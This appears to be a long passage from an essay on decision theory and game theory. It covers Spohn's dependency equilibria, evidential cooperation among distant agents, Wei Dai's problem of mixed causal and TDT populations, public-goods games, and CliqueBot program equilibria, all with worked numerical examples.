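For given values of p and q, a player can use the threshold to decide what to do, but it doesn't determine which beliefs of the two players are consistent with each other. Nash equilibrium can't determine this either, because it assumes that the choices are independent. Wolfgang Spohn thought of an equilibrium concept without this assumption in 1982 but dismissed it as nonsense, since it seemed to require each player's act to influence the other's. He later changed his mind, and *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) briefly states the theory.

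The definition starts with a joint probability distribution Pr over the pairs of acts that the players might choose. Let u be Row's payoff function, and let y range over Column's acts. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for every act a that Row chooses with positive probability and every alternative b,

Σ Pr(y | a) u(a, y) ≥ Σ Pr(y | b) u(b, y),

where each sum runs over y, and if the same holds for Column with the roles reversed. For a correlated equilibrium, the right-hand side would contain Pr(y | a) instead of Pr(y | b). A player would then ask how b would do if the other's act stayed as likely as it was under a. In Spohn's test the probabilities change with the act.

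If a player might choose either act in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both must have the same expected payoff, so p − q is exactly 1/2. For example, suppose both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 1/8. Then the probability that the other player cooperates is p = 3/4 given that I cooperate and q = 1/4 given that I defect, and each act has an expected payoff of 1.5. Spohn finds a family of these symmetric equilibria, with payoffs from 1 to 2 for each player.

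He also finds lopsided equilibria. In the most extreme, three outcomes have probability 1/3 each: both cooperate, only Row cooperates, or both defect. For Row, p is 1/2 and q is 0, so each act is worth 1. For Column, the corresponding probabilities are 1 and 1/2, so each act is worth 2. This is the worst Row can do in a dependency equilibrium. A later paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, *Dependency Equilibria: Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, proves that no player's expected payoff can fall below its security level, the most it can guarantee itself with a single act. Row's security level here is 1, which it can guarantee by defecting.

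Certain mutual cooperation raises a difficulty, because defection then has probability 0, and the usual formula for a probability conditional on defection divides by zero. Spohn's official definition therefore uses a sequence of distributions that give every pair of acts some positive probability and approach the proposed equilibrium. The inequality has to hold in the limit. For each whole number n above 2, let the probabilities be as follows:

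- both cooperate: 1 − 1/n − 2/n²
- both defect: 1/n
- only Row cooperates: 1/n²
- only Column cooperates: 1/n²

When n is 10, both players cooperate with probability 0.88 and both defect with probability 0.1. Then p is about 0.99 and q about 0.09, so cooperating is worth 1.98 and defecting 1.18. As n grows, p approaches 1 and q approaches 0, and the two values approach 2 and 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

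The result depends on how the sequence approaches mutual cooperation. In this sequence, when one player defects, the other nearly always does too. If the rare defections were independent, q would approach 1 and defecting would be worth 3. The definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists. A player who is certain to cooperate thus also needs a belief about what the second player would do if the first defected. Spohn and colleagues give an equivalent definition in which players have such beliefs even about events of probability 0. How to treat these cases is partly a matter of choice. Under Spohn's definition, all Nash equilibria are dependency equilibria, but *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a stricter definition that excludes some of them.

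Dependency equilibrium allows many outcomes besides cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Spohn and colleagues prove that any pair of acts at least as good for both players as some dependency equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. Mutual swerving in Chicken is an example. With Spohn's payoffs, two drivers who swerve get 6 each, a lone swerver gets 2 while the other gets 7, and a crash gives both nothing. If both drivers get the same payoff, the most each can get is 5.25 in a correlated equilibrium and about 4.67 in a Nash equilibrium. Swerving can also be the better choice when the link between the players' choices is weaker than cooperation requires in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the other driver swerves with probability p given that I swerve, and q given that I keep straight, then swerving is worth 2 + 4p to me and keeping straight is worth 7q. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.7, I should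 swerve, for 5.6 rather than 4.9.

Some dependency equilibria are bad for everyone. In Hi-Lo, two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if they differ. If each player is convinced that the other will do the opposite of its own choice, both choices are worth nothing, so neither player has a reason to change. In another game, Rowena tries to match Colin's choice of heads or tails, and there is a dependency equilibrium in which she always succeeds. Colin could win half the time by tossing a coin if her choice were independent of his, but he believes that she will match him whatever he does.

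Spohn suggests that players choose an equilibrium that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this leaves only mutual cooperation, but many games have several such equilibria. His theory shows that cooperating can be rational given certain beliefs, but not that rational players will have those beliefs.

Spohn and colleagues also prove a counterpart to Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem. If the players mutually know their shared conditional beliefs, and know that everyone maximises expected payoff conditional on the act, those beliefs form a dependency equilibrium. The theorem covers the evidential twins that the original one excludes, though the players still have to know what the others think. (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that each dependency equilibrium can also take the form of a "correlated embedded equilibrium",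 a concept from the theory of learning agents.)

### Common causes and the causal objection

Spohn argues that the other player's probability of cooperating can depend on one's own act without any magic, even though the two prisoners sit in separate cells. The argument uses a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach: if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. Spohn and colleagues point out that the prisoners committed crimes together for years, during which each could influence how the other thinks. The police can stop them communicating now, but cannot undo that earlier influence. Each prisoner's act is caused by a state of mind, and the two states of mind have a shared history.

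Causal decision theorists usually reply by treating a choice as an intervention from outside the model, which cuts the act off from its earlier causes, including any common cause. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, responds that players can include their own states of mind in the model. Besides leading to an act, a state of mind may have other effects, such as on the partner's state of mind, and he argues that a rational player should take these into account.

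In a dialogue in the same paper, Spohn's opponent grants that the prisoners' minds have become entangled but objects that a prisoner alone in a cell is still free to break the link. If the partner is going to cooperate, defecting yields 3 rather than 2. The partner can work this out too, so both will defect. Spohn calls this the hardest question. He admits that a prisoner who breaks the link seems to harm only the partner, and he wonders whether there could be joint commitments that are irrational to violate. He claims only that the players may see their situation as entangled, and that cooperating is rational if they do.

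An evidential player can answer more directly that deciding to break the link is itself evidence about the partner. If the partner's mind works the same way, it is probably breaking the link too, and the payoff will be 1 rather than 3. A causalist will not accept this, even if the two choices have a common cause. In the smoking case, causalists already agree that a lesion causes both the smoking and the cancer, and they still choose to smoke. Reichenbach's principle explains how the choices could be correlated without one affecting the other, but not why a player should act on the correlation.

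Evidential players face a further difficulty, because they may already know their own dispositions. Suppose that a shared past has made both prisoners loyal or both disloyal, with equal probability. Loyal prisoners cooperate 90% of the time and disloyal ones 10%, and their choices are otherwise independent. For a prisoner who does not know its own type, p is 0.82 and q is 0.18, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.64 and defecting 1.36. But a prisoner who knows by introspection that it is loyal also knows that its partner is loyal. Then p and q are both 0.9, and defecting has an expected payoff of 2.8 and cooperating 1.8. The shared past supports cooperation only if the prisoner's choice is evidence about its partner beyond what it already knows by introspection.

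Spohn and colleagues hold that a player's state of mind already determines which choice is rational. On their account, the player does not first observe that state and then choose, and being aware of it is not like receiving information. They describe the pattern of mental states from an outside observer's point of view and ask whether each player could be content with its own part in it. This avoids the difficulty but changes the question, because a prisoner who has to decide what to do is not an outside observer of the pattern.

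### Links between strangers

Copies of the same agent can expect their choices to match because they run the same code, and partners in crime can base that expectation on their shared history. Agents that share neither code nor training need some other reason to treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's.

Shared rationality might make my choice evidence about the other player's. In his 2003 paper, Spohn hopes that two rational players can rely on a common insight into what their situation requires, though he grants that this part of his account may be mysterious. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that players in the same situation must act alike, so they either both cooperate or both defect. Spohn considers this argument hasty, because mutual defection satisfies the principle equally well and because the principle is hard to apply when the players' positions differ.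 The principle also requires both players to have the same standard of rationality, which players who are alien to each other may lack. Even if two strangers are both persuaded by the case for cooperating, their choices are linked only if one would probably have rejected that case had the other rejected it.

Ordinary social life may also make my choice evidence about the other player's. Spohn and colleagues argue that social norms consist of conditional expectations, in which each person complies if the others do and expects the same of them. They add that people constantly predict one another and do so better than chance. That is plausible, but beating chance may not be enough. If the other player is equally likely to match my choice whichever act I choose, that probability must be above 75% for cooperating to have the higher expected payoff.

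Records of past games could supply p and q. Spohn and colleagues suggest that players count pairs of moves, not only the opponent's moves. Suppose that in 100 past games the first player cooperated 40 times, and the other player also cooperated in 32 of those games. In the 60 games where the first player defected, the other cooperated in 12. Then p is 0.8, q is 0.2, and the gap is wide enough. These figures help with a new opponent only if whatever linked the earlier pairs also links the new one. A record of games between friends, for instance, is a poor guide to games between strangers.

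With no records, a player might still treat its own choice as a sample of one from the population both players belong to. If it considers every rate of cooperation in that population equally likely, cooperating raises its estimate for the next member to 2/3, and defecting lowers it to 1/3. The gap between these estimates is 1/3, so the player should defect. The gap is larger if the player thinks that either nearly everyone cooperates or nearly everyone defects. For example, it is 0.81 if the rate is equally likely to be 95% or 5%. But information about other members makes the player's own choice less informative. If every rate was equally likely at first and the player has since seen five of ten others cooperate, the gap is only 1/13.

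The most ambitious proposal concerns strangers who can never meet. Evidential cooperation in large worlds is the idea that agents in parts of the universe with no causal contact can gain by helping to realise one another's values, because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere do the same. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a Bayesian game. An agent's type consists of its values and its circumstances, and each type has beliefs about how common the other types are. When there are many agents and their contributions simply add up, a compromise benefits a type if

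(probability of other types) × (gain from their compromise) ≥ (probability of one's own type) × (loss from its compromise).

If there are several other types, one adds up the gains from each. The loss counts because agents elsewhere with the same values also compromise, and so do less for those values. Suppose half of all agents share a type's values and half have different ones, and a compromise gains 2 from each agent with different values and loses 1 from each agent with the same values. The expected gain is 1 and the expected loss is 0.5, so the compromise is worthwhile.

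Treutlein also considers uncertainty about whether the others are similar enough, or reason in the right way, to take part. He argues that one need not model this uncertainty separately, because one can include it in the beliefs about types. If only two fifths of the agents with different values would reciprocate, those who would are 20% of all agents. The gain then falls to 0.4, which is less than the loss of 0.5, so the compromise is no longer worthwhile.

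Treutlein extends dependency equilibria to Bayesian games. He proves that any outcome that is better than a Bayesian equilibrium for some types, and worse for none, is a dependency equilibrium. In the Bayesian equilibrium, every agent pursues only its own values. As in Spohn's theory, cooperation is consistent with a suitable set of beliefs. The model takes those beliefs as given and assumes a common prior, which Treutlein says is an important assumption to relax. Whether distant strangers decide alike is still an open question, and it can't be settled mathematically.

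### When only one player believes in the link

Row can be wrong to believe that its choice is evidence about Column's. If Column defects whatever Row does, Row gains nothing by cooperating because of that belief. Such a Column could be a causal decision theorist, but it could also be an evidential decision theorist who thinks the two players have little in common, or a functional decision theorist who disregards their shared upbringing because that upbringing did not give them the same decision procedure.

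Even when players agree about all the probabilities, the link can be strong enough for only one of them to cooperate. Suppose both accept an expert's forecast that gives a probability of 0.5 to both cooperating, 0.4 to only Column cooperating, and 0.1 to both defecting. If Row cooperates, Column is certain to cooperate, and if Row defects, Column still cooperates with probability 0.8. Row's gap is only 0.2, so Row defects. If Column cooperates, Row cooperates with probability 5/9, and if Column defects, Row is certain to defect. Column's gap is 5/9, so Column cooperates and gets 0. The forecast is not a dependency equilibrium, because it gives Row a 0.5 probability of cooperating when Row has reason to defect.

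Spohn and colleagues observe that players who disagree about how their choices are linked would each be playing their own subjective game, with unpredictable results. They also model players who privately revise their beliefs step by step, and find that the players may settle on different equilibria or not settle at all.

*Entangled equilibria and the twin prisoners dilemma* works through a case where the players disagree about how strongly their choices are linked. Both think the link is perfect when they cooperate with equal probability and weakens as their probabilities move apart, but Column thinks it weakens faster. If d is the difference between the probabilities, Row takes the strength of the link, k, to be 1 − d², and Column takes it to be 1 − d. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and the post finds two others. In one, Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time,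 which gives Row 1 and Column 2.5 on average. In the other, Row cooperates about 71% of the time and Column never does, which gives Row about 0.29 and Column about 2.41.

Row's behaviour in the last case is hard to defend, because it would get 1 by always defecting. Row keeps its probability of cooperating where it is because it expects that if it cooperated less, Column would too, even though Column's probability of cooperating is already zero.

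## Who does better when causal and noncausal agents are mixed and cannot be told apart?

A noncausal player can do worse than a causal one even if it never mistakes a causal opponent for its copy. This can happen when it knows how many players are causal but not which ones. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, raised this problem in 2009. It is usually called 2TDT-1CDT, after a version with two agents that follow timeless decision theory (TDT) and one that follows causal decision theory (CDT).

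### From program designers to a population

Dai first imagined two people who each design a program. The programs face some one-player problems, such as Newcomb's, and then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against each other with their code hidden. Each designer receives their own program's total score. A TDT program does well in Newcomb's problem but may also cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A designer who thinks the other designer's choice is independent of their own would rather add an exception that makes the program defect there.

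The three-program version gives the designer a reason to avoid TDT. A powerful being called Omega has built two TDT programs. One wants only paperclips and the other wants only staples, so neither cares what the other gets. A human designer submits a third program, whose code the other two read. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play one round, and neither knows which opponent it has. In Dai's payoffs, each program gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and its opponent gets nothing.

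Suppose the designer submits a causal program. Each TDT program that plays is equally likely to meet the other TDT program or the causal program. The other TDT program will choose as it does, and the causal program will defect. Cooperating therefore has an expected payoff of 2.5 and defecting a payoff of 1, so the TDT programs cooperate, and the causal program gets 6 if it plays. If the designer submits a third TDT program instead, all three cooperate and it gets 5 if it plays. Even a designer who follows TDT should therefore submit the causal program. The other programs read the submitted code, so the designer's choice affects them causally, and the two theories treat that effect the same way.

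With the earlier payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating would be worth 1 to each TDT program, the same as defecting. With a larger majority of TDT agents, cooperating is worth more. Dai restated the problem for a whole population in a 2023 post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Most agents follow TDT or UDT, a few are causal, nobody knows which are which, and they are paired at random for a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Dai observed that the causal agents do better, and asked what this implies.

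### Payoffs when types are hidden

Let f be the share of agents that follow TDT. Suppose everyone knows f and the TDT agents all choose alike. If a TDT agent cooperates, its opponent cooperates with probability f, so cooperating is worth 2f. If it defects, so does everyone else, and it gets 1. The TDT agents therefore cooperate if f is above 1/2. This is the earlier threshold for p − q, with p = f and q = 0.

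A causal agent always defects. If the TDT agents cooperate, it gets 3 from each of them and 1 from every other opponent, so its average payoff is 1 + 2f, where f is the share of opponents that follow TDT. The table gives the payoffs when nine tenths of the agents follow TDT, including when agents can see each other's types.

| f = 0.9 | Each TDT agent | Each causal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Types hidden, TDT agents cooperate | 1.8 | 2.8 |
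| Types hidden, TDT agents defect | 1 | 1 |
| Types visible | 1.9 | 1 |

When agents cannot tell the types apart and the share of TDT agents, f, is above 1/2, a causal agent always scores exactly 1 more than a TDT agent. This is the gain from defecting, since both types meet the same mixture of opponents. The TDT agents are still better off cooperating. If f is 0.9, they score 1.8 each, but would score only 1 if they all defected. If their choices were less closely linked, so that one TDT agent's cooperation raised the probability of another's by only k, cooperating would be better for them only if f × k were above 1/2. With f at 0.9, k would have to be above about 0.56.

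If a causal agent switched to TDT, its payoff would fall from 2.8 to 1.8, because one switch hardly changes f in a large population. This weakens a common argument for the logical theories, that causal agents would want to adopt them. They often would in Newcomb's problem, where a causal agent that expects a predictor to examine it tomorrow has a causal reason to become an agent that leaves the thousand dollars today. In Dai's population, a causal agent has no such reason, and should even be careful not to hand its decisions to a program that follows TDT.

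The TDT agents don't want to switch either. Each expects that if it became causal, the other TDT agents would too, which would lower its payoff from 1.8 to 1. Everyone would get 2 if all the agents used TDT and 1 if all were causal, but an agent that switches to TDT gives up 1 and gives its opponents 2, so the choice between the theories has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The choices of agents that have not yet settled on a theory may be correlated. Suppose that 60% of a population already follow TDT, 10% are causal, and the other 30% are undecided but will all adopt the same theory. If the undecided agents adopt TDT, each gets 1.8. If they adopt CDT, each gets 2.2, because the TDT agents are still a majority and still cooperate. Now suppose that only 40% already follow TDT, 30% are causal, and 30% are undecided. If the undecided agents adopt TDT, they create a majority of 70% and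 each gets 1.4. If they adopt CDT, the TDT agents remain a minority, so everyone defects and gets 1. The undecided agents should therefore adopt TDT only if cooperation depends on their doing so.

### If the better-paid type spreads

Suppose that payoffs are numbers of offspring, and that offspring inherit their parent's decision theory. If TDT agents start at 90% of the population, they have 1.8 offspring each and causal agents have 2.8, so the TDT share falls to about 85% in the next generation, then to 78%, 69%, 56% and 41%. Once the share is below half, the TDT agents defect in this game just as causal agents do, every agent has one offspring, and the shares stop changing. If the population changes gradually instead of in whole generations, the share stops at about one half. Cooperation disappears, but many TDT agents remain.

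One answer to this argument is that TDT agents could defect from the start if they cared about evolutionary success. Whether they should depends on how they measure success. Over the five generations in the example, the number of TDT agents grows about 7.5 times, whereas it would have stayed the same if everyone had defected. The number of causal agents grows about 99 times, but this doesn't hurt the TDT agents if there is room for everyone. If the environment can support only a fixed number of agents, growth in one type crowds out the other. TDT agents who care about their eventual share of the population should then defect from the start, which would keep their share at 90%.

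The same distinction matters in a single tournament. *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes 99 agents with a logical decision theory (LDT) and one causal agent, each playing every other agent once. If the LDT agents cooperate, each scores 196, with 2 from each of the 98 other LDT agents and nothing from the causal agent, which scores 297. If they all defected, every agent would score 99. A reader of Yudkowsky's page objected that the LDT agents aren't losing, since they do better by cooperating than by defecting. That is correct if agents want high scores. If only an agent with the highest score wins anything, cooperating guarantees that the LDT agents lose, and they should defect so that everyone ties.

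### If agents can see each other's types

When types are visible, a TDT agent cooperates with other TDT agents and defects against causal ones. If TDT agents are a fraction f of the population, each gets 2f + (1 − f) = 1 + f. A causal agent gets 1, because everyone defects against it. At f = 0.9 the payoffs are 1.9 and 1, so the ranking reverses. TDT agents also no longer need to be a majority to benefit from cooperating, since even at a tenth of the population they get 1.1 each. A causal agent would now gain by switching to TDT if the others could see that it had switched.

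At f = 0.9, making types visible lowers the population's average payoff from 1.9 to 1.81, because TDT agents stop cooperating with causal agents. Each TDT agent gains 0.1 and each causal agent loses 1.8.

The ranking can also reverse if TDT agents recognise only some of the causal agents. Suppose TDT agents always recognise each other, but mistake a causal agent for one of their own with probability e. A TDT agent cooperates with anyone who looks like a TDT agent, and gets 2f + (1 − f)(1 − e). A causal agent gets 1 + 2ef. At f = 0.9, the TDT agents do better if e is below about 0.47. For example, TDT agents get 1.88 and causal agents 1.36 at e = 0.2, but 1.84 and 2.08 at e = 0.6. Causal agents therefore have an incentive to get better at passing for TDT agents, which could eliminate the TDT agents' advantage.

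### Is the advantage due to causal decision theory?

Some participants in the 2023 discussion denied that the problem counts against TDT in particular. One of them compared it to other situations in which people think their choices are correlated with yours but you know they are not. This is always an advantage, like being the only person who can cheat without getting caught.

The comparison correctly explains why the causal agents gain, but it wrongly implies that the TDT agents have a false belief. Dai points out that nobody is tricking them. They know that a tenth of the agents are causal, and each assigns a probability of exactly 0.1 to its next opponent being causal. Since they already know the makeup of the population, they would need information about the individual they are facing to do better.

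Yudkowsky argues that the causal agent's success has little to do with the details of its theory. He imagines adding an agent, LDT-Prime, whose algorithm differs slightly from the LDT agents', so that it no longer sees its choice as varying with theirs. LDT-Prime defects and does as well as the causal agent in the tournament, and it does better than the causal agent in other problems like Newcomb's. A rock with "defect" painted on it would do equally well in the tournament, though not in those other problems.

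It is less clear that an LDT agent could become LDT-Prime. If it decides to alter its algorithm to escape the link, the other LDT agents will do the same, and they will all defect. The argument also depends on how much the algorithm has to differ to break the link. If a slight difference is enough, LDT agents written by different people would rarely cooperate in the first place, and Dai notes that the theory would then have little practical use. Otherwise, a slightly different LDT-Prime cooperates like the rest and gets no advantage.

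### The advantage of being in a minority

Another explanation is that the causal agents gain because they are few. Suppose two groups make up 90% and 10% of the players in a tournament. Each group decides beforehand what all its members will do, and aims only to maximise their average payoff. A player who cooperates gives up 1 and gives its opponent 2. If everyone in the larger group cooperates, each member gives up 1 and receives an average of 1.8 from other members, because 90% of its opponents are in the same group. In the smaller group, each member would give up 1 and receive only 0.2. The larger group therefore cooperates and the smaller one defects, whatever the other group does. Their average payoffs are 1.8 and 2.8, the same as for the TDT and causal agents, although neither group uses causal decision theory.

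In a further example, all the agents use UDT, with 90% in blue rooms and 10% in red rooms. An updateless agent chooses a policy for both colours before it learns its own. Cooperating in every room gives an average of 2, and cooperating only in blue rooms gives 1.9, so an agent in a red room should cooperate too, rather than treat itself as part of a separate minority and defect. This reasoning does not help if the agents have always known their colours. Each might then look for some feature that puts it in a small minority, such as a serial number, and if they all did so, they would all defect.

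Dai replies that only a causal minority can profit from a majority of the other type. In the two-group game, the smaller group gains whichever group it is. But if the population is 90% causal and 10% TDT, the causal agents defect, so the TDT agents defect too, and everyone gets 1. This suggests to Dai that CDT is more stable under evolution.

The asymmetry is real, but the behavior that protects causal agents also lowers their payoffs. A defecting minority cannot exploit a causal majority because the majority's members never cooperate, even with each other. If they could choose as a group, as the players in the two-group game do, they would cooperate and each get 1.8 instead of 1, while each member of the minority would get 2.8.

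Dai also objects to the idea that TDT agents are at a disadvantage because they care about a larger group. They don't have to care about each other, as the paperclip and staple programs show. Each TDT agent maximises its own expected payoff, which equals the average payoff of TDT agents only because they all make the same choice.

### Defecting as a deterrent

TDT agents might also defect to discourage others from being causal. This could work in the three-program version, where the TDT programs read the submitted code before they play. If they defect whenever the third program is causal, its designer gets 1 by submitting a causal program and 5 by submitting a TDT program, and so submits the TDT program. But if the designer expects them to cooperate regardless, the causal program is still the better choice. Dai accepted that both outcomes were possible and changed the game so that Omega builds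 the two TDT programs only after the designer has finished, and tells them nothing about the designer. They might still infer that someone designed the third program.

In a population, TDT agents lose more by trying to deter causal agents and are less likely to succeed. At f = 0.9, each TDT agent loses 0.8 in a round of defection. If that round persuaded every causal agent to switch, everyone would then get 2 per round, only 0.2 more than the TDT agents got before, so they would need four rounds to make up the loss. A causal agent also has little reason to switch. Since types are hidden, nobody can reward it for switching, and it would rather let others restore cooperation by doing so. The TDT agents could announce that they will defect unless almost everyone follows TDT, but one agent's switch would rarely determine whether that condition is met. If causal agents arise by random mutation,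 deterrence cannot work because nobody chooses to be one.

### Payoffs and rationality

Yudkowsky's other defence of LDT is that the tournament does not treat the agents equally. Suppose an LDT agent and a causal agent each see a $20 bill in the street. Two days earlier, Omega bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output in this situation is to pick up the bill. The LDT agent leaves the money and the causal agent takes it. The causal agent regards the test as fair, since Omega has gone and anyone who now picks up the bill gets $20. The LDT agent replies that Omega attached a terrible consequence only to the LDT algorithm's choice. Yudkowsky considers the tournament similarly unfair, because an LDT agent faces 98 opponents that mirror its choice, while a causal agent faces 98 that do not.

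For any decision theory, someone can invent a problem that rewards agents for using a different one, so losing in such a problem is weak evidence against a theory. The tournament is a more serious case than the $20 bill because nobody has set out to punish LDT. The agents have the same payoff table and the same kind of opponents, but differ in how many of those opponents think as they do, which could easily happen without an Omega. Yudkowsky concedes that the tournament seems natural or realistic in some sense, and that even the $20 bill technically refutes the general claim that LDT agents end up rich in a strictly wider class of fair problems than causal agents do.

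The causal agents' higher payoff does not show that CDT is the rational theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing about functional decision theory, recalls the standard view that it is sometimes better to be irrational. One of his examples is the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. A causalist who calls the cooperating twins irrational despite their higher payoffs cannot then treat the causal agents' 2.8 as proof that those agents are rational. Supporters of TDT who recommend it because its followers end up richer in Newcomb's problem have to explain why the same test should not count against it here. Their best explanation is that a TDT agent compares 1.8 with 1 and takes the larger, since 2.8 is available only to an agent whose choice the others do not share. A causalist can say something similar about Newcomb's problem, where the million dollars was never available to someone the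 predictor expected to take both boxes.

In his 2023 post, Dai still considered the problem open and was not sure whether UDT was on the right track.

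## Why can a group that cooperates internally look alien from outside?

Game theorists usually model each player separately, as someone who chooses a best response to fixed beliefs about everyone else. An outsider who applies this model to each member of a group will make wrong predictions if the members treat their choices as linked. Even an outsider who knows every payoff and calculates correctly may think the members are needlessly accepting lower payoffs.

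### Contributing to a public good

A lighthouse is a public good, since ships can use it whether or not their owners helped pay for it. *Evidential Equilibria in Static Games* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2012) describes a typical laboratory version. Six players have 20 each and simultaneously decide how much to put into a common fund. Each unit in the fund pays 0.4 to every player. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 48. A player who keeps everything while the other five contribute everything gets 60, and if nobody contributes, each player has 20. A contributed unit costs its owner 1 and returns only 0.4, so a causal player keeps everything whatever the others do. The only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

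Now suppose that k of the six players use the same noncausal procedure and know it. Each of these k members expects the other members to do as it does, and the outsiders contribute nothing. If the members contribute everything, the fund contains 20k and each member gets 8k. If they keep their money, each has 20.

| Members (k) | Each member's payoff from contributing | Each member's payoff from keeping | Members' choice | Each outsider's payoff |
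|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20 | Keep | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | Keep | 20 |
| 3 | 24 | 20 | Contribute | 44 |
| 4 | 32 | 20 | Contribute | 52 |
| 5 | 40 | 20 | Contribute | 60 |
| 6 | 48 | 20 | Contribute | – |

The members therefore contribute only when there are at least three of them. Contributions from outsiders would not change this, because they would add the same amount to the members' payoffs whether or not the members contribute.

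An outsider who watches three members contribute will think that each has wasted 12. By the outsider's calculation, a member who kept its money would have had 36 rather than 24, made up of its own 20 plus 16 from the other two members' contributions. The member rejects this calculation because it doesn't expect the other two to contribute if it keeps its own money.

When the group has only two members, both keep their money as causal players would, so the usual model predicts them perfectly and an outsider sees nothing odd. If a third member replaces one of the outsiders, all three members contribute, although the payoffs have not changed. Behavior alone does not show how players decide. Six players who form three separate pairs contribute nothing, just like six causal players. If they form two separate groups of three, everyone contributes, just as if all six belonged to one group.

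The members don't have to be certain of each other. Suppose that a player's decision to contribute raises by m the probability that each of the other five contributes. The expected return on each unit is then 0.4(1 + 5m), which is more than 1 if m is above 0.3. The threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 1/2. A weaker link is enough here because the player can gain from five others instead of one.

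### Altruists, contracts and linked choices

An outsider who wants to keep the usual model can change the payoffs instead. Economists say that people have social preferences if they care about what others receive as well as their own payoff. Suppose a player values each unit that someone else receives as much as *a* units of its own. A player who contributes a unit loses 0.6 after its own return and gives the other five players a total of 2, so it contributes if 2*a* is greater than 0.6, or *a* is greater than 0.3.

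This is the same threshold as for m, because in both cases the player compares a loss of 0.6 with a fraction of 2. The altruist counts part of what it gives the others, while the selfish noncausal player counts part of what it expects to receive from them. If the same people always play together, an observer can't tell from their contributions which explanation is right.

Changing the other players can distinguish altruists from selfish members of a linked group. An altruist with a at 0.4 contributes even if the other five players are strangers who contribute nothing, whereas a selfish member of a linked group contributes only if enough other members are playing. An outsider who has seen three members contribute might take them for altruists and invite one to a game with five strangers. The outsider would then be surprised when that member kept everything.

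A secret contract is harder to rule out. If three causal players agreed that anyone who kept their money would pay a fine of more than 12, all three would contribute. Two causal players would not sign such a contract, because it would leave them with 16 each instead of 20. Contracts would therefore lead to the same change between two members and three as linked choices would. The outsider would have to know whether the players had been able to make and enforce an agreement to tell the two explanations apart.

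### Cliques of programs

Programs can also form a group by recognising each other's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes CliqueBot, a program that reads its opponent's source code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit a CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with programs certain to cooperate with it.

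CliqueBots do surprisingly well in a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega repeatedly picks three agents at random from a large population and lets each read the others' code. Each agent then either cooperates, which gives 3 children to each of the other two, or defects, which gives itself 2 children. Children inherit their parent's decision procedure, and each agent wants only to maximize the number of its own children.

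Three TDT agents cooperate and have 6 children each. If two TDT agents meet an agent that always defects, they still cooperate, because each then has 3 children rather than 2. The defector has 8, 2 from its own move and 6 from theirs. A single TDT agent who meets two defectors defects too. If t is the share of TDT agents in the population, and the rest always defect, the average number of children is

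- 2 + 2t + 2t² for a TDT agent;
- 2 + 6t² for a defector.

These are equal when t is 1/2. TDT agents have more children than defectors when they are a minority and fewer when they are a majority, so the population settles at half TDT agents and half defectors.

A CliqueBot in this game cooperates only if both other agents are CliqueBots. When two CliqueBots meet a defector, they have 2 children each instead of the 3 they could have had by cooperating, but the defector also has only 2 instead of 8. CliqueBots also exploit TDT agents, since a CliqueBot that meets two of them defects and has 8 children. If the population starts with equal numbers of all three types, a CliqueBot has 3.11 children on average, a TDT agent 2.89 and a defector 2.67. CliqueBots eventually take over, whatever the starting proportions.

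As in Dai's population, TDT agents who cared about their eventual share would act differently, here by refusing to cooperate whenever the third agent was an outsider. A defector would then face hostility from agents who used to tolerate it, although their decision theory had not changed.

The CliqueBots succeed only because they all have the same code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a CliqueBot that defects against a copy of itself with one irrelevant change, such as an added comment. The two programs reason in exactly the same way, but each treats the other as alien.

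Suppose a population contains two such cliques, with 60% and 40% of the programs, and they play the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Members of the larger clique average 1.6 and members of the smaller one 1.4, so the larger clique grows while the smaller one shrinks. With ten cliques of equal size, every program averages 1.1, barely more than if they all always defected. Nine encounters in ten end in mutual defection, and an observer who can't read the code sees only occasional cooperation with no apparent pattern. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of CliqueBots to a war between incompatible cliques.

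A programmer could give each CliqueBot a list of other programs to accept. Barasz and colleagues find this unsatisfactory, because someone outside the program has to decide in advance which programs belong on it. They prefer agents that can work out for themselves whether an opponent is worth cooperating with.

### Cooperation without kindness

Agents with a logical decision theory can cooperate with each other without being good-natured, though outsiders may take their cooperation as a sign that they are. These agents defect against a rock that always cooperates, just as they would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor had filled the closed box regardless of what they would do.

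A selfish agent of this kind therefore has reason to treat an outsider well only if somebody's choice depends on whether it will. Suppose a prisoner knows where a treasure is buried and promises the jailer half of it in return for release. The jailer can't tell whether the prisoner will pay and puts the chance at 50%. That makes the deal worth a quarter of the treasure on average, so the jailer opens the door. But the jailer would also have opened it for a prisoner who was certain to break the promise. The prisoner gains nothing by being the kind who pays and loses half the treasure, so a selfish prisoner with a logical decision theory keeps it all.

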